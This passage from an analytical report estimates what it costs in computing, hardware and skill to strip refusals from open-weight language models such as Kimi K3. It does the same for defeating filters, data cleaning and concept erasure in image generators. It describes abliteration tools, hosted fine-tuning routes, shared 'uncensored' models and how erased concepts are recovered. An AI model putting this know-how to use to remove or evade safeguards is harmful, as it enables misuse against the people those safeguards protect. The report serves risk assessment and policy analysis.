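The original training of gpt-oss-120b also cost about a million times as much as the training that undid its refusals. OpenAI reports 2.1 million GPU-hours for the original training, which would cost $4.2 million at $2.00 an hour, and Burzyński and colleagues spent $4 on training to undo the refusals. The $4.2 million is a low estimate of what the model cost to build, because it leaves out research, staff and failed runs.

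A more useful comparison for a misuser is with training a base model to follow instructions without ever adding refusals. A base model, which some developers also publish, has been through pre-training but has not yet been trained to hold a conversation or refuse requests. The *Token Buncher* appendix estimates, based on three published projects with models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, that this training takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours, roughly 270 to 1,400 times as many as an attack on the finished model. At $2.00 an hour, that is $1,000 to $5,120, compared with $3.66 for the longest attack.

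Those ratios are probably too high for someone who would accept a rougher result. They compare processors of different generations, and the three projects were trying to make good general assistants. Volkov cites a much smaller effort, Stanford's Alpaca, which turned a 7-billion-parameter base model into one that follows instructions in 24 GPU-hours, or $48 at the same price. This limits the protection refusal training can offer. Even if a developer made refusals permanent, a person with access to the base model could get around them for between $50 and a few thousand dollars in computing, depending on how capable they needed the result to be.

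### Whether removal is getting more expensive

Volkov argued in 2024 that the computing needed to remove a model's safeguards had fallen from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. This overstates how much the methods improved, because he compared models with similar scores on a general knowledge test, and newer models reached those scores at much smaller sizes. The first 65-billion-parameter Llama, Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, all scored about 68%. Volkov also estimated the 2022 figure by scaling Alpaca's 24 GPU-hours up to 65 billion parameters, so it describes the computing needed to teach a model to follow instructions, not to remove its refusals.

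Someone who needs a fixed level of ability, though, does save as models shrink. They can choose a smaller model than they would have needed two years earlier, which takes less memory and time. Someone who always wants the most capable open-weight model gets no such benefit.

Volkov expected costs to fall by another factor of two to ten in 2025, but the later measurements don't show this. Removing the safeguards from Llama 3 8B took five minutes in 2024. In 2026, the 7-billion-parameter model in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision* took four GPU-minutes on a faster processor, and the *Token Buncher* attacks took far longer than either. These researchers had other aims, and none of them repeated Volkov's experiment on a newer model. Any further savings would also be small, since cutting a removal from five minutes to one saves about 13 cents at $2.00 an hour.

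The price of computing also appears to have fallen, though the rentals were for different machines. Zhan and colleagues paid $6.50 an hour in 2023, Volkov's figures imply about $3.30 in 2024, and typical rates in the 2026 papers were $2.00 to $2.74 for an ordinary data-centre processor.

Removal could still become more expensive if developers made refusals harder to remove. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer releases in five pairs of open-weight models and found no uniform increase in difficulty, so a newer release date alone doesn't justify a higher cost estimate.

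Model size is the only factor that has clearly been raising costs. The largest open-weight models now have more than a trillion parameters. The rule above is not enough at that scale, because the weights do not fit on a single processor even at four bits each.

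## Hardware for the largest open-weight models

Most of the removals priced so far ran on a single rented processor, but the largest open-weight models need a whole cluster. This stops most hobbyists, even if the models' refusals are as weak as other models'. But renting a large enough cluster for a day costs a few thousand dollars, and the model only has to be altered once. Hardware is a bigger obstacle to running the altered model afterwards, though companies that host models for paying customers can remove much of that obstacle too.

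### How much memory a model needs

A model has to fit in GPU memory before anyone can do much with it, and the space its weights take up is easy to work out:

**memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter**

A 70-billion-parameter model stored at eight bits (one byte) per parameter needs about 70 gigabytes, which just fits on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Kimi K3, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, is 40 times as large as a 70-billion-parameter model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the download, lists its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, so K3 needs at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before allowing for any working memory.

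Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out processors, measured the download at 1,561 gigabytes, about 11% more than the simple formula gives. The download is larger because the four-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights, and the part of the model that handles images adds a little more. The extra size raises the minimum from 18 processors to 20.

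Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, spread over four machines. The software splits every layer of the model into equal slices, one per processor, and K3's dimensions divide evenly only among 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 processors. Sixteen would not have had enough memory to hold the weights. On 32, the weights filled 57% of the memory, leaving the rest for the text the model was working on and other overheads.

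Newer processors have more memory, so fewer of them are needed. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a widely used free program for running language models, reports that K3 barely fits on one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. AMD says eight of its MI355X cards, with 288 gigabytes each, can hold the weights with room to spare. These are minimums for running the model at all. Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for a commercial service, according to Northflank, another hosting company.

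### Why a mixture of experts saves computing but not memory

K3 is a mixture of experts, like gpt-oss-120b, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Most of its layers contain 896 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks 16 of them for each token. Including the parts that every token passes through, K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, or just under 4%.

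The amount of arithmetic per token is therefore closer to that of a 104-billion-parameter model. All 896 experts still have to be held in memory, because the router may pick any of them for the next token. A user can keep some of them in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than GPU memory, but each answer then takes much longer.

People who rent hardware for K3 are therefore paying mostly for memory, and the processors have far more computing power than a short job needs. This differs from smaller models, where the computing cost of removing refusals was almost negligible.

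### What a cluster costs to rent

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that cloud companies advertise. In November 2026, the median hourly rental price for one Nvidia processor was $3.92 for the H100, $4.61 for the H200, $7.99 for the B200 and $9.32 for the B300. Offers for the same processor varied widely, from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour for an H200.

Customers pay less if they commit to a longer rental or let the rental company take the machines back at short notice. Hyperstack ran K3 on such interruptible machines for $64 an hour, or $2 per processor. Amazon is at the high end of the price range. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists its prepaid price for a machine with eight H100s at $47.76 an hour, or $5.97 per processor.

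The table gives prices for the smallest clusters on which people have run K3 or said it will run. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends one of them, two machines with eight H200s each. Monthly prices are for 720 hours.

| Cluster | Price basis | Per hour | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 H100s | Hyperstack, interruptible | $64 | $46,100 |
| 32 H100s | Sarı, median | $125 | $90,300 |
| 32 H100s | Amazon, prepaid | $191 | $137,500 |
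| 16 H200s | Sarı, median | $74 | $53,100 |
| 16 B200s | Sarı, median | $128 | $92,000 |
| 8 B300s | Sarı, median | $75 | $53,700 |
| 8 B300s | Sarı, median with a commitment | $40 | $28,900 |

Older processors have become cheap, but the ones best suited to very large models have not. The median price for the newest group in Sarı's index rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although some of that rise may reflect newer, more expensive processors entering the group.

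Someone with enough money may still be unable to get the machines. In Sarı's November snapshot, companies confirmed stock for only 10% of their B300 listings, 15% of their B200 listings and 30% of their H100 listings. Some of the rest may also have been available, because many listings didn't include stock information. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster to buying drugs. A misuser who wants K3-sized hardware for one weekend may therefore have to wait for it, or use a large provider that asks more questions.

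### Holding, altering and running the model

The cost of a cluster depends on how it will be used. A copy of K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Running or altering the model requires loading the weights into GPU memory, and altering it may take more memory than running it.

The extra memory needed depends on the method. Training every parameter takes about 12 bytes per parameter by Volkov's figure, which would be 33.6 terabytes for K3, or 420 processors of 80 gigabytes. Almost nobody outside a large company or a government could arrange that. Low-rank fine-tuning needs far less because the original weights stay frozen. If the add-on had the same proportion of trainable parameters as the Llama add-ons described earlier (0.26%), training it would take about 87 gigabytes on top of the weights, an increase of less than 6%. Training would also need some temporary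 working memory, but the 32 H100s that run the model would probably be enough. A weight edit involves no training, though someone still has to run the model to find the pattern to suppress.

At the earlier rate of 0.01 to 0.23 GPU-hours per billion parameters, altering K3 would take roughly 1 to 644 GPU-hours. The high estimate applies the high rate to all 2.8 trillion parameters, which works out to about 20 hours and $2,500 on 32 H100s at the median price. The low estimate applies the low rate to only the active parameters and comes to about $4, which is unrealistic because it leaves out the time needed to set up the cluster. Hyperstack's machines took about 32 minutes to download the weights and 11 more to get the model running, which would cost about $90 at the median price.

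A single attempt would therefore cost between $100 and $2,500 in computing. If trial runs added the same proportion of computing as in the earlier estimate for Gemma 4 31B, the top of the range would be about $6,000. These figures are extrapolated from models of 70 billion parameters or fewer. They could be too low, because processors on separate machines spend time waiting for each other, or too high, because the 0.23 rate came from reinforcement learning that trained every weight. Computing could easily become the largest expense, whereas for smaller models ten hours of labour at $30 an hour cost more than computing.

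Altering the model is a one-time expense, but running it costs money for as long as anyone uses it. A person who rents a cluster alone pays for much more capacity than they can use. In a vLLM test, 16 of Nvidia's GB300 processors generated 118 tokens per second for one user, or about 425,000 tokens an hour. At the B300 price, those processors would cost about $149 an hour, or roughly $350 per million tokens. Drafting several tokens at once raised the speed to 370 tokens per second, which lowers the cost to about $112 per million. Companies that host K3 charge around $15 per million output tokens because they serve many customers at once on the same machines.

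### How hosting turns hardware into a fee

Hosted inference means a company runs a model on its own machines and charges customers for what they use. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out. Most charged $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output, the same as Moonshot. A customer who sends 10 million tokens and receives 2 million pays $60, which is less than one hour's rent for every cluster in the table except the cheapest. These companies offer K3 with its refusals in place and don't make them easier to remove, but their prices show how cheaply people could use an altered version if a host agreed to run one.

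Customers who use hosted fine-tuning also don't need to rent a cluster to change the model. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, launched its Tinker service in October 2025, according to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*. Tinker uses low-rank fine-tuning, runs on the company's own clusters and charges by the amount of text processed. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that Thinking Machines had opened the service to everyone and added Kimi K2, K3's one-trillion-parameter predecessor.

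*Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists the price of training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as $0.44 per million tokens from July 2026. Huynh, who works for a competing company, estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting processors for small models but is good value for large mixtures of experts. A removal on the scale of Volkov's would use perhaps a million tokens. Even if K2 cost a hundred times as much per token as the small Qwen model, the training fee would be about $44. A removal could be bought this way only if the host allowed the training data.

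The host can check the training examples it receives, as OpenAI began doing after the 2023 tests of its own service. It can also trace customers through their accounts and payment details. But it loses control of the trained model if customers can download it. Sacra says Tinker users can download saved versions of their models, so closing an account would not undo a completed removal of the safeguards. This makes hosted fine-tuning riskier for an open-weight model than for a closed one, whose altered copy stays on the company's servers.

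Hosts do not appear to apply a common standard. In *Tinker*, the announcement that ended its waitlist, Thinking Machines invites anyone to sign up. The waitlist may only have been a way to manage demand, but it also gave the company a chance to check who was applying.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's own service, where a filter was active, with the official weights at another host, which had no such filter. This single audit comes from a small organisation and covers one outside host. NVIDIA (2026) also offers K3 online and tells users that they are responsible for adding guardrails before they deploy the model. A customer turned away by one host may therefore find another with fewer checks.

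### What the Kimi K3 licence requires

Moonshot's licence for K3 places some conditions on "model as a service" businesses, which The Indian Express reports are those that let others run or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a business and its affiliates have more than $20 million in combined revenue over any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3, or anything derived from it, for any commercial purpose.

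The $20 million threshold covers all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from K3. The newsletter Interconnected argues that almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it. Companies that only pass requests to another host, or that build K3 into a feature of their own product, do not count as model-as-a-service businesses.

A separate clause requires a company to display the name "Kimi K3" in its product if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Companies that use the model only internally are exempt from both requirements, and so are customers of Moonshot's own products and its certified partners.

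These terms could give Moonshot some influence over large hosts, because it could refuse to sign with a company that served altered versions or require the host to screen its customers. But the agreements reported so far are about money. According to Outlook Business, Moonshot has been seeking a share of revenue from large American cloud companies and has already signed similar deals with smaller ones. A host with less than $20 million in revenue needs no agreement, and a licence won't deter someone who alters K3 in private to use it for a crime.

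### Whom the hardware stops

The main argument that hardware protects the largest models is that few people can run them at home. Analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to run K3 on their own machines because of the cost. A hobbyist with a gaming card can alter an 8-billion-parameter model in an afternoon but cannot load K3, and is unlikely to spend $6,000 to test whether removing its safeguards works.

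The cost of hardware may offer limited protection because only one person or group has to remove the safeguards. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, notes that anyone with enough computing power can adapt an open-weight model and pass it on. A company, a government agency, a criminal group or a university lab with access to a cluster can afford a few thousand dollars. The result, published as an add-on, might be around 15 gigabytes, about 1% of the size of the model. A $6,000 removal shared by a thousand users costs $6 per user.

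Both arguments are partly right. Hardware does little to stop a determined group from making an altered K3, but it limits how many people can use one without a host. Running it themselves means renting a cluster for $40 to $190 an hour, whereas an altered small model costs later users almost nothing because it runs on a computer they may already own. The limit would remain if hosts refused to serve altered versions of K3, but a single willing host would largely remove it.

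This also depends on how much a misuser needs the largest model. K3, for instance, is much worse at hacking than the best closed models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

### How soon smaller models catch up

Any protection from size also shrinks as smaller models improve. *K2-Horizon* (2026), published in November, about four months after K3's weights, describes a 375-billion-parameter mixture of experts with 23 billion active parameters. The paper ranks it first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and of carrying out tasks with software tools. At four bits per parameter, its weights would take about 188 gigabytes and fit on three 80-gigabyte processors, while K3's would need 20. Three H100s cost about $12 an hour at the median price.

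That does not show that the smaller model has caught up with K3, which the paper seems to have left out of at least some of its comparisons. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, the paper ranks the 375-billion-parameter model second among open-weight models, behind Z.AI's GLM-5.2. Moonshot reports scores of 88.3 for K3 and 82.7 for GLM-5.2 on the same test. If those scores are comparable, which is uncertain because the models used different supporting software, K3 is still ahead of both. GLM-5.2 also beat the smaller model by a wide margin on advanced science questions.

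Four months was enough for a model about one-seventh of K3's size to compete with most other open-weight models on everyday technical work, but probably not enough to match K3. For a misuser whose task doesn't need the best model, hardware already costs closer to $12 an hour than $75. Someone estimating the cost of a particular misuse should price the smallest model that can do the job, and check every few months whether a smaller one will do.

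## Skill needed, with automated tools and ready-made models

Labour was the main cost of removing refusals from models small enough to fit on one processor, and it is also the cost that has fallen most. In 2023, the people who removed refusals could write and run training code. Since late 2025, someone who can install a program and type a command has been able to remove them. Downloading or renting a model that somebody else has already altered takes even less skill.

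### Writing the training code

The researchers who published the 2023 removals already knew how to train language models. They had to choose a method, write or generate harmful examples, fit the training into a rented processor's memory, and notice when a run had gone wrong. Until November 2025, removing refusals took a working knowledge of a model's internals, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of the people who publish altered models. Customers of paid fine-tuning services needed less skill because they only had to supply examples.

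The main problem for people at this level is the quality of the altered model. It may stop refusing but lose some of its ability, as Volkov's fine-tuned Llama 3 8B did on school mathematics, and the same recipe can give different results from one run to the next. 10a Labs found that 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning methods published only one altered model. The work may have been too hard for them, or they may have got the model they wanted.

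### Running an automated tool

In late 2025, a developer published a free program that makes the weight edit automatically. A user gives it two lines of instructions and may have the result within minutes, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR report. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the work used to require a senior data scientist and can now be done on a $400 laptop. His company sells safety testing, so he has a commercial reason to stress how easy the edit is.

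The Financial Times used the tool to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to its article, which The Irish Times reprinted as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The article does not give the size of the model, the machine used or the technical background of whoever ran the test, so the ten minutes can't be compared with the GPU times that researchers have measured. The test does suggest that people outside AI laboratories can now remove a model's safeguards.

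The number of altered models rose sharply once the tool came out. 10a Labs found none made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's total. People had published about 89 new altered models a month over the previous 22 months. Over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month, and the number of people who had ever published one grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

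The tool probably caused only part of this increase. It accounted for 54% of new altered models in early 2026. If that share held throughout, people were still making about 155 a month in other ways, well above the old rate of 89. People may have used the tool for some of those 155 too, since 21% of the altered models have no sign of how they were made. Interest in altered models was probably growing anyway.

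A user of an automated tool still has to work at a command line, have enough memory for the model, and choose a model the tool supports. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) covers four automated tools and sixteen models, and compares the quality of the results only for models on which the tools ran successfully. A beginner whose model doesn't work with the tool has to switch models or learn enough to fix the problem.

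The harder part is telling whether the edit worked. The tool scores its own results by looking for stock refusal phrases near the start of each answer. Young checked these scores against a separate judge and found they agreed on average but differed by several percentage points for individual models. The tool also estimates how far the edited model has drifted from the original, but Young found that a low estimate did not guarantee the model had kept its abilities. A user who trusts both measures could end up with a model that still refuses some requests or has become worse at the task they wanted it for.

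Some of the damage is hard to see even with testing. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested altered models from two families on harmless decisions. The original models had refused none of their 10,800 decisions, so there were no refusals to remove. In both families, the altered models were more optimistic, gave longer justifications and used fewer words of uncertainty. Their stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other, although the same producer had altered both in the same way. This matters most to beginners, who are less able to check an answer and may rely on the model's expressions of uncertainty.

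### Downloading or renting an altered model

In 2023, people could already use a ready-made "uncensored" model instead of training their own, but they had fewer to choose from and running them was more awkward. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin et al., 2025) counted 42 new "uncensored" models on Hugging Face in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025.

A second group of people makes altered models easier to run by compressing them and repackaging them in formats that work on ordinary computers. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 repackaged copies for each altered original, and three accounts had made 52% of the copies. One of the three takes requests from the public, so a person who can't compress a model can ask someone else to do it. Its request pages have about 3,000 discussions.

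How easy a model is to run seems to affect its use more than how easy it is to alter. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. People were creating about 30 of these a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the automated tool appeared, while a service that installs a model with a single command was maturing. The timing doesn't prove that the service caused the growth, but 43% of the applications mention it in their instructions.

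Of the 1,643 applications, 110 connect to the messaging app Telegram, where the end user only has to send a message. 10a Labs used a language model to classify all the applications, and no person checked the results. The model classed 25% as openly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or malware. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

Renting an altered model takes the least skill. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that in 2026 a startup in Palo Alto was selling access to an altered version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Customers could use it through a web browser, and the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks, according to SC Media's summary of a TechCrunch report. Paid access was probably not new when reports of the service appeared around the start of September, since Gizmodo describes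 the GLM version as the latest model from a company founded in 2025.

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so even at four bits per parameter its weights would need at least five 80-gigabyte processors. Customers who rent access need neither the hardware nor the skill, but they give up privacy. The startup told Gizmodo that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. It says the service is for security testers who need a model that will imitate an attacker.

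10a Labs describes another company that paid a well-known maker of altered models to make one. The company sells an uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens and reports that the model it commissioned refuses 2.2% of requests. Services like these were still rare in late 2025. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found one uncensored model among the 529 on the marketplace OpenRouter that October.

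### How many ready-made models work

People who download an altered model most often go wrong by choosing a bad one, since nobody checks that the models work as labelled. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) sent harmful requests to 71 public models from four families and had another model judge the answers. He classed 57 as uncensored, while the other 14 still refused. All 71 appear to have been presented as altered, and if so, about one in five had failed. Hurtado tested as many models as his single workstation could process and did not pick them by result, so the sample is small but probably not biased towards successes.

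Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models, which complied with an average of 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unaltered ones. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as versions with 70 billion. Someone downloading a model therefore doesn't need a large one to avoid refusals, although smaller models usually know less.

Other tests give higher figures. Hadley reports that two altered models from public sites complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. The company Alice used the automated tool on six models, and the altered versions each complied with 96% to 100% of 110 dangerous requests, according to *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), a post by its co-founder. Neither result shows what someone would get by picking a model from a list, because Hadley's group included its two models as a worst case and Alice made its own.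 Sokhansanj's 80% is probably a better guide to that.

All four tests measured compliance, not the quality of the answers. Hadley, who argues that altered models are a serious threat, also warns that removing refusals from the largest models is uncertain and can make them perform worse. The share of altered models that comply and are as capable as the originals is therefore probably below four in five, but these tests do not show how far below.

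### Counting altered models

Published counts range from about 3,500 to nearly 12,000, mostly because the people doing the counting defined an altered model differently.

| Source | What was counted | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | "Uncensored" models among 700,000 on Hugging Face | 11,598 | 2025 |
| Sokhansanj | Uploads whose name, tags or description suggest altered safeguards | 8,608 | 2025 |
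| 10a Labs | Altered originals | 3,471 | March 2026 |
| 10a Labs | Repackaged copies | 8,164 | March 2026 |
| NPR | Models that Hugging Face lists as abliterated | Over 6,000 | May 2026 |
| The tool's author, in the Financial Times report | Models made with his tool | Over 3,500 | May 2026 |

Duplicates are the biggest problem in counting altered models. 10a Labs found more than twice as many repackaged copies as originals, and its count of originals could include the same weights twice because it counts uploads. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the labels on 1.86 million Hugging Face models to build family trees that link each model to the one it came from. One IBM model had 146 descendants. Of the 18 that came directly from it, five were fine-tuned versions and the rest were compressed copies. A count of altered models could follow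 the same links and treat compressed copies as one model, but it would depend on uploaders labelling their work correctly, and about a third of the models on the site have no descriptive page.

Search terms also inflate the totals. Sokhansanj's list included "roleplay", which also finds models made for interactive fiction. 10a Labs discarded 30% of its 17,727 search results as false matches, again relying on a language model whose judgments nobody checked. The 10a Labs count leaves out models published before 2024 and those on other sites, so the true number of originals could be higher.

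NPR counts over 6,000 listings of abliterated models on Hugging Face, compared with about 600 in 2024. The listings probably include many copies. Abliteration was also new in 2024, so some of the tenfold growth reflects people switching methods. NPR also reports a separate finding, by a research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, that abliterated models now outnumber those altered in other ways.

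Judging by 10a Labs' data, the tool author's figure of 3,500 is probably too high as a count of separate removals. If 54% of about 338 new models a month came from his tool, it had produced roughly 800 by early March 2026 and would have reached about 1,200 by May. With an average of 2.4 copies of each original, 1,200 originals and their copies would total about 4,100 uploads, so his figure is plausible if it includes copies. He may also be counting models that 10a Labs missed.

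### What a download count measures

The tool's author also says that people have downloaded models made with it 13 million times, or about 3,700 times per model. The number of people who have one is unclear, because Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, as Sokhansanj points out, and someone who runs a model on a newly rented machine each time may download it repeatedly. The site also hides the counts for some uploads. The totals don't include copies shared elsewhere or people who use an altered model through a hosted service.

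Software also adds to download counts. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads an old model as part of its own testing (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence*). The paper's team included Hugging Face staff and used the site's internal records. They counted one download per user per day and, for some comparisons, ignored downloads made more than a year after a model's release. They also left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which were more than half of the 1.88 million on the site.

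Nobody has published download figures cleaned in this way for altered models, and outside researchers can't apply the per-user rule themselves because they see only the public totals. Even the cleaned count can overstate use, because a program that automatically downloads a model every day still adds 365 downloads a year.

Averages are misleading too, because a few models account for most of the downloads. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, but the tenth most downloaded had more than 2.5 million. Sokhansanj found that the top 20 providers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads. Most altered models probably reach hardly anyone. The 13 million figure is good evidence that demand is large, but it could easily represent far fewer than a million people.

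### How soon an altered version appears

By Volkov's count, a good altered version of Llama 3 70B took 20 days to appear in 2024. The training takes under an hour, so nearly all of that time went on waiting for someone with the skill and interest to do the work well and publish it.

Recent models seem to have been altered sooner after release. The tool's author told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Hurtado writes that altered versions of major releases appear within days, and Hadley says the same of large open-weight models. Z.AI planned to publish the weights of GLM-5.3 about two weeks after launch, and the startup was selling its altered version by around the start of the following month. The altered version therefore probably followed the weights by no more than two or three weeks, for a model about ten times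 the size of Llama 3 70B.

These intervals don't all measure the same thing. Volkov measured the time until a good version appeared, while the 90 minutes is the developer's own account of his tool, and the article doesn't give the size of the model or the quality of the result. An altered version of a popular small model will probably appear within a few days. The largest models may take weeks, and a model that few people care about may never get one. A misuser who wants an altered version of an unpopular model, or can't wait, still needs to be able to run the tool themselves.

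### How one person's work lowers the skill others need

Automated tools and ready-made models reduce the labour part of the earlier cost formula. Suppose that writing the training code takes ten hours, running the tool takes one hour, and finding and testing a ready-made model takes ten minutes. At $30 an hour, the labour costs $300, $30 and $5. If only 57 of every 71 ready-made models work, a downloader needs about 1.25 tries on average, which raises the last figure to about $6.

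The tool's author did the skilled work once, and several hundred people who had never published an altered model have since published one. Anyone who downloads one of these models can skip the work of altering it. According to 10a Labs, one account published 192 altered models, which other people turned into about 1,800 repackaged copies. Only 24% of those who alter models also repackage them. One person can therefore remove the refusals, a second can compress the result, and a third can build an application around it. The person who uses the application needs none of their skills.

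10a Labs argues that acting against the few people who repackage models would affect more of the supply than acting against the many who alter them. Hugging Face no longer carries the profile and models of one of the three largest repackagers, which had published 936 copies, but other copies of those models are still available. Removals like this could make it harder to find a ready-made version of the next model and temporarily raise the skill needed. The tool's author told NPR that he is working to keep it available if hosting sites start taking down altered models.

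## Safety filters and erased concepts in image generators

People were sharing altered image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures, before altered chatbots became common. Stability AI released the best-known open-weight family, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, and Black Forest Labs followed with Flux in August 2024. Image generators don't hold conversations in which they could refuse a request, so developers rely on other safeguards. They can check each picture with a filter, remove a subject from the training data, or alter the finished generator so that it no longer produces a subject (concept erasure). Going by the published tests, someone who has the weights can defeat any of these for about a dollar of computing or less.

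### Filters on the user's own computer

An output filter checks a finished picture and blocks it if it seems to show something banned. When the filter and the generator both run on the user's computer, the picture exists there before the check begins, and the user decides which programs run and what happens to their results.

Leaving out a filter doesn't change the generator's weights, so it takes no training examples or processor time and cannot make the generator worse. Labour is the only remaining term in the earlier cost formula. Ten minutes at $30 an hour would cost $5, and later users pay nothing if someone shares a copy of the software without the filter. Making the filter more accurate does not raise the cost of leaving it out.

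When a company runs a closed model on its own servers, output filters often make it harder to produce images of people without their consent, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute. The company can also tighten its rules for everyone at once. Early in 2026, X restricted how its chatbot Grok could edit photographs after reports that users were sexualising pictures of women and children, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026). The case also shows that a hosted filter protects people only if the company has chosen to block the request.

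### Subjects left out of the training data

Removing a subject from the training data ought to be a stronger safeguard, because the weights then contain nothing to uncover. But developers rarely find every picture of the subject, and a generator can learn a new subject from a few pictures.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test. Child-safety organisations recommend removing pictures of children from training sets that also contain adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. The researchers tested whether this would prevent abuse imagery. For ethical and legal reasons, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses.

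The best of more than 20 automatic methods tested found 94% of the pictures to remove, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures with no child in them. On a training set of billions of pictures, a 94% detection rate would leave millions behind. Removing the pictures also made the generator worse in other ways. For example, on one of the two training sets, the cleaned model was worse at drawing playgrounds.

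Creţu and colleagues measure protection as the time an attacker needs:

**time needed = time to alter the model + time per picture × number of attempts**

The paper counts the attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. If one picture in four succeeds, that takes 11 attempts. Each picture takes seconds on a graphics processor, so the attempts add very little time. A developer would want the total time to be very long, and the paper gives 20 years as an example.

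Without any alteration, the cleaned models produced the stand-in within 12 attempts. After 16 minutes of more training on one processor, they needed at most one more attempt than models trained on the full data. Their pictures still differed somewhat from those of the uncleaned models, so the training did not completely undo the cleaning. Creţu and colleagues conclude that cleaning gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

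Better detection would not have changed that conclusion. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers chose a cartoon character that first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The model failed to draw it in 100 attempts, five for each of 20 descriptions. After further training on 200 pictures, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. The researchers repeated the test with the letters of the character's name scrambled, in case the name had given it a hint, and the model succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts.

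The defender pays far more than the attacker. Checking one training set of 34 million images took eight A100 GPUs nine days, or 1,728 GPU-hours. At $2.00 an hour, the check cost about $3,500, while the 16 minutes that undid most of the work cost 53 cents. The researchers had rejected a more accurate detector because it would have cost $23,400 and taken an estimated 11,920 days.

Some researchers argue that open weights would be secure only if altering the model took about as much effort as training it from scratch. Training the first Stable Diffusion models took tens of thousands of GPU-hours. Teaching a missing concept to an image generator is easier than teaching one to a language model, because anyone can recognise a suitable picture.

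### Whether erased concepts come back

Developers turned to concept erasure partly because cleaning the training data means retraining the whole model, which costs far more. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing 100 subjects in 4.3 seconds on one A100, which would cost about a quarter of a cent at $2.00 an hour. It has always been uncertain whether erasure removes a subject or only makes it harder to prompt for.

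Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested all seven erasure methods they knew of by September 2023 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased artistic styles, objects, the likenesses of two celebrities and sexually explicit content. Without changing the weights further, they searched for an input that would bring the subject back, using a few example pictures from an image search as a guide. For ten everyday objects, such as a church and a parachute, they generated 500 pictures and counted how often an image classifier recognised the object.

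| Erasure method | What it alters | Recognised after erasure | Recognised after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.9% | – |
| Ablating Concepts | Weights | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | Weights | 0.2% | 60.1% |
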